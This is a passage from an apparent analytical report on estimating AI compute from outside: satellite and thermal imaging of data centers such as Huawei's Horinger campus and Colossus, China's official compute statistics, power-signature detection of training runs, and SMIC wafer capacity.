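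For such buildings, an analyst can estimate power from floor area. Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, studied 403 large American sites and used floor area to fill in missing power figures. The sites averaged about 1,600 watts per square meter, so a building of 20,000 square meters would have a capacity of 32 megawatts. Individual sites can differ widely from that average. The sites in Virginia and Wyoming both average 18,000 square meters, but the study estimates that each of the two in Wyoming uses about four times as much electricity as a typical one in Virginia. Guidi and colleagues also point out that newer AI buildings can draw much more power per square meter than older cloud facilities, which means that floor area would tend to underestimate the capacity of the sites that matter most here.

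### Ajman and Colossus 1

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz questioned the usefulness of images in late 2024, arguing that the number, type and power consumption of chips are hard to determine from them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* responds with two case studies. The study is not fully independent of Epoch AI, since its author had helped annotate Epoch AI's images, but it mainly tests whether images can be used to check company statements and permits.

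In October 2024 the Emirati company Khazna announced that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with 20 halls of 5 megawatts each. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before the announcement shows the outline of the site and disturbed earth. An image from that May shows only fenced yards and temporary storage units, which nobody could have recognized as a future data center.

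Khazna's next statement fits the images less well. On April 21, 2025, it said that the steel structures were complete. An image from April 3 shows a building with unfinished foundations, and part of the foundation was still bare in late August. The company may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", as the study notes. Khazna had also promised to be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but in April it gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase. Since data centers typically take 18 to 30 months to build, an analyst could have doubted the original date without any images.

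The second case is Colossus 1, xAI's older site in Memphis. The local utility had published the capacity of two substations there, 8 and 150 megawatts. Images showed a third substation about as large as the 150-megawatt one next to it, so the author inferred a similar capacity, and the utility's plans confirmed this. The inference was easy because the neighboring substation was nearly identical and its capacity was already known.

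Permits were a poor guide to the number of gas turbines at the site. The Federation of American Scientists reports that xAI had permission for 15 temporary turbines, but photographs from an airplane in April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing turbines, and an October image shows 12. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, also counted 12 and estimated about 16.5 megawatts for each. With 300 megawatts from the grid, that gives the site roughly 500.

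This supply figure agrees well with estimates of demand. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts IT power at 340 megawatts, or 476 megawatts in total at a peak PUE of 1.4. Anthropic, which rents the whole site, said in May 2026 that it had more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 chips. Epoch AI's count is 230,000 chips, which it took from public statements, including Musk's, rather than from images.

The study also concludes that satellite images are better for following construction than for watching a finished site, where little changes on the outside. It describes them as poorly suited to finding unknown data centers, because the buildings can look too generic. Automated searches might change that, but they are still mostly conceptual, according to the study.

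### How much compute the known sites cover

Epoch AI's database covered 13 American sites with about 15 percent of the world's AI compute when it launched in November 2025. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated the database's share at 46 percent, measured against its chip sales figures, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent.

The central estimate is that there is about 1.2 times as much compute outside the database as in it, and the interval runs from about a quarter as much to more than twice as much. The known sites have 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. If the chips outside the database are equally efficient, they would need about 18 gigawatts, enough for 180 sites of 100 megawatts each.

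Few of the sites missing from Epoch AI's data are likely to be secret. Epoch AI generally leaves out data centers that opened before 2024 and studies the largest ones first, and it says that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount. Its count of chip sales covers only Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, so the total omits chips from smaller makers. The coverage figure is therefore a poor guide to how many sites a determined search would miss.

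The comparison is also too imprecise to detect a single hidden site. If 15.7 gigawatts is 46 percent of the total, the world's AI chips need about 34 gigawatts. A secret one-gigawatt data center would be 3 percent of that, and the uncertainty in the coverage estimate is many times larger. A comparison limited to one country would be more sensitive because the total is smaller, but it would require good figures for that country's chips.

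Epoch AI named an owner of the chips at 90 percent of the 96 sites in one version of its database, but a user at only 74 percent. It was not confident in all of those names. Coverage is much thinner outside the United States, even though Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad to balance the database. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which mapped the data in 2026, included only three sites in China. Globaia attributes this to the limits of open sources, not to where companies are building.

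## Huawei's data center at Horinger

Huawei, China's largest developer of AI chips, has a data center campus in the Horinger New Area, part of the city of Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. Outsiders have far fewer documents about it than about data centers in Texas or Tennessee, so the campus is a better test of what one state could learn about another. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Epoch AI, 2026), Cottier and Bye estimated the campus's computing power at 81,000 H100e, using satellite images, Chinese public documents and estimates of Huawei's chip sales.

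### Which buildings hold AI chips

The campus has three zones, called West, South and North. Workers began clearing land in all three in October 2023, after an official ceremony, and demolished villages to make room. By February 2025 one building in the West zone was structurally complete, and one in the South zone lacked only some of its cooling towers.

The buildings are nearly identical, each three stories high, but they have different amounts of cooling equipment on their roofs. In an image from August 2026, one building in the North zone had three cooling towers and a few small chillers, and Cottier and Bye could see no cooling equipment on its neighbor. The roofs in the South zone had many more towers and chillers. Because racks of AI chips give off so much heat, Cottier and Bye judged that the North zone was unlikely to hold powerful AI chips and left it out. Huawei could still add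 cooling later, as it did at one of the South buildings, but the equipment had not changed for at least six months.

An analyst who estimated power from floor area would have wrongly counted the North zone in full. Floor area would also have been a poor guide to power within the South zone, where Epoch AI estimates that one building has almost twice the power of another.

Four buildings remained, two in the West zone and two in the South. Epoch AI's cooling model for American sites gave them a combined IT power capacity of 286 megawatts. Huawei's documents indicate that the campus has "hypernode" servers, designed mainly for training and running large models. But the campus probably serves many kinds of customers, and if ordinary cloud servers occupy part of the four buildings, the compute estimate is too high.

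### Signs that a building is running

Epoch AI first checked that each building had its cooling, backup generators and parking lot, and that construction had stopped. A finished building may stand empty for months, so Epoch AI then looked for signs of activity.

The most useful sign that a building was operating was colored "ghosts" on its cooling fans. Satellite cameras record different colors a fraction of a second apart, so a turning blade appears in a different place in each color. The ghosts appeared on the first West building in June 2025, and an image from March 2026 also showed what looked like condensed water vapor above some of its towers. By then the first South building had new cooling towers, but it showed no vapor and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch AI did not count it as running at full capacity. By May its fans showed ghosts and cars were parked between the building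 and its generators, so the crane no longer counted against it. Readers can work out each building's contribution from the following history in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.

| Building | Running by | IT power | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (West) | June 2025 | 42 MW | 19,000 H100e |
| 4 (South) | May 2026 | 45 MW | 22,000 H100e |
| 5 (South) | August 2026 | 83 MW | 40,000 H100e |
| 2 (West) | December 2026 (forecast) | 46 MW | 23,000 H100e |

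The dates for the first three buildings are the latest they could have started operating. Building 5, for example, was almost complete on May 12 and its fans were turning on August 18, so it could have started at any time in between. Epoch AI had seven high-resolution images of the campus. A government with its own satellites could take many more and narrow these gaps.

Building 2 showed no sign of operation. According to a local government announcement, it had passed a "completion acceptance filing" around September 23, 2026. Epoch AI estimated a start date of December 22 by allowing three more months for installing servers, which is a guess about how fast Huawei works.

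Turning fans prove only that part of the cooling is on. In *Meta Huntsville*, Epoch AI counted an American site's computing power as zero even though one building had colored fans, while construction continued around another. Operators may run fans to test them before the servers arrive. Vapor isn't conclusive either, because its visibility depends on the weather. A cooling tower in Inner Mongolia may give off visible vapor in March but not in August.

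### From 286 megawatts to 81,000 H100e

The four buildings could support 286 megawatts of IT power if every rack were in use. Epoch AI reduced this to roughly 216 megawatts, based on a reported rack occupancy of about 76 percent. Subtracting the 46 megawatts of Building 2, which was not yet running, leaves 170. Using 286 megawatts as the campus's current IT power would therefore overstate it by about two-thirds.

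Cottier and Bye next had to work out which chips those 170 megawatts supply. Huawei owns the chips, so it almost certainly made them, but no image shows which model is in the racks. They inferred the model from the date each building started, as Epoch AI does at American sites, by looking at what Huawei was selling four months earlier. This gave a mixture of the Ascend 910C and the older 910B for Building 1, and only the 910C for the other two. They estimate that the site has about 105,000 910C and 8,000 910B chips, which works out to 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of servers, storage and networking.

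Huawei's disclosures put a 910C at about 0.76 H100e:

105,000 × 0.76 ≈ 80,000 H100e

The 910B chips supply most of the small remainder. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, so the true figure could plausibly be less than half the central estimate or nearly double it.

Error in the cooling model accounts for only part of that range. The model's usual error of up to a factor of 1.4 would here mean 58,000 to 113,000 H100e. The occupancy rate is also uncertain, because it covers the whole Horinger New Area and not just Huawei's campus. If Huawei had filled every rack in the three running buildings, they would hold about 107,000 H100e. But newly opened halls could just as well be emptier than average.

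The inference from sales dates to chip type is the weakest step. The chips planned for a sixth building show how much a mistake could change the estimate. Huawei was still constructing that building in August 2026, and Epoch AI expects it to open around February 2028. It can reportedly hold 100,000 chips of the newer Ascend 950 series. At 76 percent occupancy, Epoch AI's forecast works out at about 37,000 H100e on 135 megawatts, or 270 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 480 in the buildings now running. If Building 5 already held chips like these, its roof would look the same, but it would have about 23,000 H100e instead of 40,000, and the campus would have about 64,000.

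Cottier and Bye also checked whether Huawei could have supplied so many chips. They estimated that the campus had used 11 percent of the 910C chips available for installation by August, a plausible share for a flagship site. But the check relies on the same sales estimates they used to choose the chip type, so an error in those estimates would affect both the check and the choice of chip.

### Colossus 2 and other Chinese sites

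Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Memphis, is the largest AI data center in the world and has about 14 times as much compute as Horinger. Even at 141,000 H100e, the top of its wide interval, Horinger would have only about an eighth as much compute as Colossus 2.

Comparing electricity alone would make the gap look much smaller. Horinger's 170 megawatts are 18 percent of the roughly 946 megawatts of IT power that Colossus 2 had in June 2026. The rest of the gap comes from the chips. Nvidia's B200 and B300 each count as about 2.5 H100e, more than three times as much as a 910C, but they need less than three times the power.

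Cottier and Bye searched China's main data center hubs and examined several of the largest candidates closely. They found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger: Huawei's campus in Wuhu and one in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, built by the data center operator VNET. The Ulanqab site may be more than slightly larger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that it has 123,000 H100e, about 50 percent more than Horinger, on 221 megawatts, and forecasts 388,000 H100e on 700 megawatts in the third quarter of 2027. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, may own and use the chips. Epoch AI assumes 910C chips at both sites, but its estimate for Ulanqab has 17 percent more compute per megawatt, and the few 910B chips at Horinger explain only a little of the difference.

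The search could have missed a large site outside the main hubs. It is also unclear what share of the hubs' facilities a search for AI sites should examine. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, maps more than 1,000 Chinese data centers of all kinds, which have a combined capacity of over 24 gigawatts. According to the paper, published estimates of China's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15.

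### Z.AI's one-gigawatt data center

In July 2026 Bloomberg reported, from one unnamed source, that the Chinese developer Z.AI had finished a one-gigawatt data center using only Chinese chips. That would be several times the size of Horinger, though according to James (2026), in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, the company had switched on only part of it. TechNode's *Z.ai completes construction of a 1GW-class AI data center using Chinese chips* (2026) called it, more loosely, "1GW-class".

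The number of chips is more informative. CFi.CN's *Z.AI建成1吉瓦数据中心仅用国产芯片 股价涨37%* (2026), a Chinese financial news item, put it at 10,000 or more so far. At Horinger's 1.5 kilowatts per chip, 10,000 chips need 15 megawatts of IT power, or about 21 megawatts with cooling and other overheads, which is 2 percent of a gigawatt. If they were all 910Cs, they would provide 7,600 H100e, less than a tenth of Horinger's compute. Z.AI also has several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each, but even five of them at this site would need only about 75 megawatts of IT power.

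Filling the site, however, would take about 475,000 chips. With a peak PUE of 1.4, one gigawatt of total power leaves about 714 megawatts for computers, which would support that many chips at Horinger's ratio of chips to power. Epoch AI's estimate of all the 910C chips Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026 is less than twice that number. Z.AI may also buy from other Chinese manufacturers, but it is very unlikely to have obtained so many chips by July.

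The report can still be true if Z.AI designed the site for one gigawatt. Designed capacity appears in plans and grid agreements, while built capacity is the cooling and electrical equipment in place, which analysts can check in satellite images. Running capacity is smaller still, and at Z.AI it may be a few percent of that gigawatt. The same distinction applies at Horinger, where Huawei may eventually have up to 50 buildings, according to one unconfirmed report. It has completed four with dense cooling, and three are running. DeepSeek's planned site in Ulanqab, also gigawatt-scale according to TechNode (2026), is at an even earlier stage.

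Companies can gain from a large number even when it is a projection. Z.AI's shares rose 37 percent on the day of the report (Chang, 2026, *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre*).

### China's official totals

The Chinese government publishes a national figure for AI computing power. Zhang Yunming, a vice minister of industry and information technology, told a press conference on April 21, 2026 that it had reached 1,882 exaflops at the end of March. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) reports the figure without its numerical precision, which is the number of bits the computer uses for each number. Chips calculate faster with fewer bits. Nine days later, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) gave the total as 1.88 million petaflops (thousandths of an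 exaflop) at 16 bits.

Epoch AI counts H100e in 8-bit operations, and so does ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. An H100 performs about 1.98 petaflops at 8 bits and half that, 0.99, at 16 bits. The official total therefore converts to:

1,882,000 petaflops ÷ 0.99 petaflops ≈ 1.9 million H100e

An analyst who mistook the figure for an 8-bit one would have estimated 950,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Xinhua later reported a total of 2,185 exaflops for the end of June, again at 16 bits, or about 2.2 million H100e. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone has about 1.7 million H100e.

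Even with the right precision, the conversion may give too high a total. Digital Today reports that a new cluster in Shenzhen has 10,000 Ascend 910C cards and delivers 11,000 petaflops, or 1.1 petaflops per card. Epoch AI's figure of 0.76 H100e per card equals only 0.75 petaflops at 16 bits. The Shenzhen figure may use another precision or include other equipment. But if officials counted every chip in China the way the Shenzhen figure does, the total for March would fall to about 1.3 million H100e.

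Earlier official figures show how easily a change in counting could be mistaken for growth. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) put AI computing at 90 exaflops at the end of 2024, out of 280 for computing of all kinds. A report on the Digital China Summit (2025) put it at 748 exaflops in the first quarter of 2025, or 35 percent of the total. The unit of measurement seems to have changed, since China did not expand its AI capacity eightfold in three months. Total computing also apparently rose almost as fast, from 280 to more than 2,100 exaflops, so AI's share barely changed. The older figures probably used 32-bit precision. MIIT's 2023 *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* set a target of over 300 exaflops for 2025, which *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) gives as 32-bit.

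Comparisons with other countries can go wrong in the same way. A South China Morning Post article, reprinted in The Star as *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), compared the 1,882 exaflops with China's entries in the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers. The Top500 measures performance at 64 bits on a standard test and includes only machines whose owners submit them, and China has stopped submitting its best machines. The article says that the two figures are not directly comparable and that the official total would fall to between 120 and 230 exaflops on the stricter standard. Most of the 6,000-fold difference therefore comes from different measures and missing entries, and is not evidence of a secret reserve of AI chips.

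A national total also doesn't show how much of the hardware is in use or suitable for training a large model. CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, says that use varies widely between AI computing centers, and singles out those led by local governments and state-backed companies. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) also says that training a large base model takes a cluster of 10,000 or more advanced chips. At the end of 2025, China had 42 clusters of at least 10,000 chips and a national total of 1,590 exaflops, according to *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (高, 2026). The article does not say how much of that total the 42 clusters provide.

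Local totals are more useful for checking a single site. A newspaper article by 廉 (2026) put Hohhot's computing power at over 125,000 petaflops in June 2026, 96 percent of it for AI. If that is a 16-bit figure, the AI portion equals about 121,000 H100e, and the two Huawei buildings then running would account for a third of it. That share is plausible, and the comparison would have shown if the estimate for Horinger were several times too high.

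Horinger and VNET's Ulanqab site together have about 204,000 H100e, or 9 percent of the official national total for June. Most of China's official AI capacity must therefore be elsewhere, and much of it is probably spread over many smaller sites, since Epoch AI found few as large as these two. The whole 2.2 million H100e would need less than 5 gigawatts of IT power at Horinger's efficiency, well under the 24 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis mapped. A total twice as large would also fit, so electricity capacity alone cannot confirm the official figure.

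## Detecting activity from heat and electricity

In December 2025 the British company SatVu published a thermal satellite image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, with pixels 3.5 meters wide. SatVu (2025) said that warm chillers, transformers and electrical yards showed which parts of the mine were active and which were dormant. An observer could use such images to check whether a finished AI data center is running. Heat doesn't show what the computers are doing, but the site's power use might if it is measured often enough, because training and inference draw power in different patterns.

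SatVu called the image "near-real-time", but it was about two years old. The satellite HotSat-1 took it before its camera failed, according to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*. ESA's *About HotSat-1* says the satellite worked only from June to December 2023. SatVu did not name the mine, but Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* (2025) says the Riot Platforms mine is in Rockdale and uses 700 megawatts.

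### What a thermal image shows

Every surface gives off more infrared radiation as it gets warmer, and a thermal camera can measure this radiation day or night. A hot chiller suggests that the computers connected to it are working, so it is better evidence than the turning fans at Horinger. It isn't conclusive, because builders often test a new cooling system with large electric heaters before the servers arrive.

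A bitcoin mine and an AI data center look alike in infrared, because a megawatt produces the same amount of heat whether it goes to mining, training or inference. An analyst may learn more from an ordinary photograph. Most AI data centers have rows of backup generators beside them, which a bitcoin mine has less need of because it can stop during a power cut.

SatVu launched a replacement satellite, HotSat-2, on March 30, 2026. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) reports that the company saw activity at a Cuban oil refinery two days before the government announced the restart. It also states that a gas liquefaction plant in Australia was running at 50 percent of capacity, but does not explain how SatVu measured this. None of the three sites in that release was a data center. The Federation of American Scientists leaves thermal imaging of data centers to future research, though it expects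 that heat from data halls, chillers and substations could be visible at this resolution.

Clouds block thermal infrared, although SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) advertises monitoring "regardless of weather". Garrett's *Monitoring Waste Heat Rejection to the Environment via Remote Sensing* describes how an American government satellite observed the cooling systems of five nuclear power plants for about two years. It took between 10 and 33 good images with clear skies, apparently for each plant, or one every three to ten weeks. Garrett concluded that continuous thermal monitoring was not feasible from satellites or aircraft.

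More satellites would shorten the gaps, and SatVu plans to build enough for 20 visits a day. Such frequent images might give a hint of what a site is doing. A data center that serves users in one country should be busier by day than by night, while a long training run should keep the load steady. But an operator can fill the quiet hours with other work, so a steady load would be weak evidence of training.

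### From heat to megawatts

The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has paid for research on extracting measurements from thermal images. The agency was interested in factories suspected of making nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, many of which use cooling towers. *Operational Cooling Tower Model (CTTool v1.0)* (Aleman and Garrett, 2015) describes the resulting computer model. An analyst uses the image to measure the temperature of the air leaving the tower. The model then tries different temperatures for the water entering the tower, calculating how warm the exhaust air would be in that day's weather, until the result matches the measured temperature. It then gives the tower's heat output.

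The analyst has to know or estimate the weather and the flow of water. The temperature in the image also needs a correction of roughly 1 to 9 degrees Celsius, according to Montanaro, Salvaggio and colleagues (2009), in *Radiometric modeling of mechanical draft cooling towers*. Errors of a few degrees matter, as the cooling tower of one gas-fired power plant in the southeastern United States shows. About 13.9 cubic meters of water pass through it every second. Multiplying this flow by the density and heat capacity of water gives the heat released for each degree that the water cools:

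13.9 m³/s × 1,000 kg/m³ × 4,186 J/(kg·°C) ≈ 58 megawatts per °C

The water cools by 6 to 11 degrees. If an analyst misjudged that drop by two degrees, the estimate would be off by about 116 megawatts, or 18 to 33 percent.

Sobecki, Garrett and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Mechanical Draft Cooling Tower Thermal Emissions from Visual Images*, estimated this tower's heat output much more accurately. They used the size of the visible vapor plumes, and their average error was 6 to 12 percent. But they had eight cameras on the ground around the tower, data from eleven weather stations and records of which fans were running. A foreign satellite operator would lack most of this.

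The type of cooling also affects the image. A cooling tower releases much of its heat as vapor, while a dry cooler releases all of it by warming the air. Two sites with the same load can therefore have very different temperatures, and an analyst who confuses the two kinds of equipment, as Epoch AI did at Fairwater, will misjudge both the heat and the capacity. If a site discharges its heat into a lake or the sea, the analyst has to look for warm water instead. At the Pilgrim nuclear plant, which discharged its heat into the ocean, one image shows the warm water flowing straight out to sea and another shows it drifting along the shore.

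Thermal images can also reveal activity that ordinary images miss. Aleman and Garrett report that cooling towers at suspected weapons sites often run for long periods with their fans off while warm water circulates through them. An analyst looking for turning fans would think such a tower was idle.

Analysts can track changes in a site's load more easily than they can measure the load itself. In *Plant Vogtle cooling tower studies*, infrared images of a nuclear plant's cooling tower clearly showed the fall in power as a reactor shut down. Much of the uncertainty about the equipment stays the same from one image to the next, so it matters less when an analyst compares them. A state could probably tell that a data center had gone from nearly idle to busy well before it could reliably estimate the center's load.

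### Why training has a rhythm

In most large training runs, thousands of chips go through the same steps together. Each chip processes its own share of the data and calculates how the model should change. The chips then exchange their results, and the next step begins only when all of them have finished. They use about 30 percent less power during the exchange than during the calculation. The cycle repeats about once a second, and the power demand of the whole site rises and falls with it.

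Servers running inference don't follow a common rhythm, because requests arrive at irregular times and servers that answer different users don't have to wait for each other. A server uses more power when it reads a prompt than when it writes the answer, but one server's demand rises while another's falls.

Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, and each chip's power draw varies by 250 watts. If the chips' power draws rise and fall together, the site's demand swings by 2.5 megawatts. If they vary independently, most of the variation cancels out, and the total typically varies by only √10,000 = 100 times as much as one chip, or 25 kilowatts.

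Real swings can be even larger. Scher and Thiergart cite a report that training Llama 3.1, a model Meta released in 2024, caused power swings of tens of megawatts. They thought an operator could probably disguise such swings with little loss of performance.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used a simulation to test whether one power meter could detect this rhythm and what hiding it would require. In the simulated data center, one large job used 90 percent of the computing power and smaller training jobs used the rest. The detector had to classify the large job as training or inference from five minutes of power readings.

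It divides the readings into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds each. For each piece, it measures how strongly the power varies at frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. It then searches for a strong frequency that continues from piece to piece and changes only slowly. The search must allow for slow change because the rhythm of a real training run drifts. Each step finishes only when the slowest chip does, so one overheating chip or congested network connection slows the whole run.

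When the operator did not try to hide, the detector caught at least 96 percent of training runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of the five-minute windows without a large training run. A simpler test for a fixed frequency caught 98 percent of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23 percent when the rhythm drifted by about 0.4 cycles per second. The new detector caught all runs at that drift.

A fairly ordinary meter is enough. It has to take two readings a second, or about 3.4 if it filters out faster variations, and each reading can average the power over no more than half a second. When each reading averaged the power over a full second, detection fell to 32 percent because the rise and fall in power largely cancelled out.

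With 288 windows a day and a false alarm rate of 1 percent per window, a data center without a large training run would set off about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the windows into one test for the whole day, with a false alarm rate of about 0.1 percent per day.

Kimpson and colleagues also simulated operators who knew how the detector worked and changed their training to avoid it. Most of the changes hardly helped. The most effective one hid 73 percent of the five-minute windows, but the day-long test still detected 87 percent of these runs. When they trained a small model this way, it needed 93 percent more compute to reach the same performance. At that rate, a three-month training run would take almost six months on the same chips. Another method needed 267 percent more compute, and the test still detected all of those runs within six hours.

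These results suggest that hiding takes more resources than Scher and Thiergart expected, but the small model had only 30 million parameters, and the amount could be different for a large one. An operator might also find a better way to hide. Almost all of the runs that escaped detection for a day would have escaped this test however long it continued.

Every detection rate comes from simulated power, which is a more basic limit. The training part uses a model that Ko and Zhu published in 2025 to study power grid stability, with its main values based on published measurements. Kimpson and colleagues built the inference part themselves and have not compared it with measurements from a real site. If real inference is more regular than they assumed, false alarms will be more common. They mention that servers working through a large batch of stored requests might draw power in a cycle similar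 to training.

Loads other than training can set off a false alarm. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five, including a regular stream of user requests and the oscillation of a chip's own power controller, and their classifiers labeled each as training at least 97 percent of the time. An alarm is therefore evidence of a regular cycle in power use, and the observer needs other information to conclude that training is the cause. Some sites may also install batteries to protect the grid from these swings, and a large enough battery would remove the cycle before it reached the meter.

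### Measurements on real chips

Three other studies from 2026 measured real hardware, but only individual chips or servers. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used the sensors built into nine models of Nvidia processor, which report power, temperature, memory use and similar quantities once a second. Over 1,404 runs, the software distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy and mistook 3 percent of the other work for training. Accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the most difficult disguised workloads.

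The other work included 36 runs of cryptocurrency mining, so sensors inside the machines can help distinguish two activities that look the same from orbit. But the operator controls the software that reports the readings and could falsify them. Rahman and Tajdari's method therefore depends on hardware that prevents tampering.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this problem by clamping their own sensor around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, they could tell training, inference and other computing apart with 97 percent accuracy, even for AI models new to their software. Training was easiest to recognize when the chip updated the model's parameters, because its power briefly dropped. They also tested four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. The software detected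 three of them at least 99 percent of the time. It detected the fourth only 48 to 88 percent of the time until they added a rule based on the brief drop in power, which raised the figure to at least 98 percent.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of sensor to record one H200 for 23.4 hours. His detector learned only what permitted work looks like and flagged everything else. It found all 188 periods of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The method needs recordings that contain only permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector is recording, the detector can later miss training without any sign that it is failing. A rival monitored against its will would not provide such recordings.

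The measurements confirm that training leaves a recognizable electrical pattern, but they only weakly support the simulated result. Kimpson and colleagues trained a model on a single Nvidia A100, and the rhythm of training changed the chip's power by only about 0.4 percent. The large swings at a data center come from many chips waiting for each other, which a test on one chip can't reproduce. The researchers plan to repeat the test with many chips and an external meter, which would be much better evidence.

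### Without a meter at the site

All of these electrical methods need a sensor at the site or trustworthy readings from it, which a rival would not allow. Thermal images cannot replace them. HotSat-1 could record video, according to ESA, but the water and metal between the chips and the outside air take much longer than a second to warm up or cool down, so the rhythm disappears before the heat reaches the chillers.

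Besides stealing grid records, a state could measure activity on the grid with devices, as Wasil and colleagues suggest. They point to economists who compared China's energy consumption with its reported economic growth and suspected the growth figures were exaggerated. The same kind of comparison could test a company's statement that its data center is fully operational. A site that averages 200 megawatts uses 144 gigawatt-hours in a 30-day month. If the power company's records for that site showed only 20 gigawatt-hours, most of its chips would probably be idle or not yet installed. Regional statistics are much less useful, since a new factory or a cold month could easily hide the difference.

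Such records may also help to find unknown sites, but their readings are far too infrequent to separate training from inference. Even a meter that reports every 15 minutes averages about 900 training cycles into each reading. Kimpson and colleagues' method requires at least two readings a second. To get them, a state would have to place a hidden sensor on the supply line or break into the monitoring systems of the site or its power company. Both are serious intelligence operations, and a state capable of them might learn more by breaking into the developer's own network, where it could find out which model the chips are training.

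Measuring the grid some distance away would be less intrusive. Swings of tens of megawatts can disturb the surrounding grid, so a sensor elsewhere on the same network might detect their rhythm. The signal would be weaker there and mixed with demand from factories, homes and perhaps several other data centers, and the observer would still have to work out which site it came from. Kimpson and colleagues assumed a meter on the site's own supply, so their detection rates don't apply to this case.

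## Huawei's chip output estimated from lithography and wafers

An analyst can also estimate a rival's compute from the factories that make its chips, before the chips reach a data center. In China this mostly means watching SMIC, the country's leading contract chipmaker, which manufactures the Ascend AI chips that Huawei designs. The analyst estimates how many wafers SMIC can process in a month, how many of them carry Ascend dies, and how many of the dies work. The result is an upper limit on finished chips, because Huawei has a greater shortage of memory than of dies.

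### Fine lines from older machines

The most advanced lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), whose short wavelength lets them print very fine patterns directly. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and export controls have kept them out of China. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a study by the American think tank CSIS, reports that ASML had been ready to ship some there in early 2020. Chinese factories use immersion machines, which send deep ultraviolet light (DUV) through a film of water. These can print 28-nanometer-class chips in a single exposure, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Mid-2030s at the earliest* (2026).

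To make finer patterns, SMIC has to multiply the lines it prints. It prints a row of lines, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines, which leaves two thin walls where each line stood. Repeating the process leaves four. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, took apart the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor that SMIC makes, and found evidence of both doubling and quadrupling. Its transistor fins were about 32 nanometers apart, and they concluded that SMIC had printed lines 128 nanometers apart and then quadrupled them.

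The chip has 113 million transistors per square millimeter, slightly more than the 108 million of N6, an older process for which the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC uses EUV. SMIC reached this density without EUV but needed many extra steps. Ahmad and Wagner expect SMIC's next process to need quadrupling on more layers.

Process names often cause confusion. "7 nm" is the name of a generation (or "node") and not a measurement of anything on the chip. Ahmad and Wagner call SMIC's newest process, N+3, a third-generation 7 nm process. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) mentions a "5-nanometer-like" technology at SMIC, which could be N+3 or its successor. TSMC's 5 nm process has about 138 million transistors per square millimeter, so N+3 is closer to 7 nm. An analyst who adds one source's 7 nm capacity to another's 5 nm capacity may be counting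 the same production line twice.

### From machines to wafers

If lithography is the slowest step in a factory, its capacity is:

wafers per month = machines × exposures per hour × running hours ÷ exposures per wafer

Suppose a factory has 10 immersion machines, and each makes 150 exposures an hour for 600 hours a month, for a total of 900,000 exposures. If each wafer needs 40 exposures, the factory can process 22,500 wafers a month, but if a denser process needs 60, it can process only 15,000, with no change visible from outside. Running hours depend on spare parts and maintenance, so a loss of servicing would also reduce capacity without changing the number of machines.

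Sales records show how many machines China has bought, but less clearly what they are for. China accounted for about 16 percent of ASML's sales in the first half of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) note in the SemiAnalysis report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that some ASML machines China could still buy legally can make 7 nm chips.

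A shortage of American machines for etching, coating and inspection, rather than of lithography machines, limited SMIC's 7 nm output in late 2024. CSIS's sources said that the company had enough immersion lithography machines at two Shanghai factories for 85,000 wafers a month at 14 nm and below. Yet it was making only 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nm. Multiplying the lines worsens the shortage, since each doubling requires more coating and etching.

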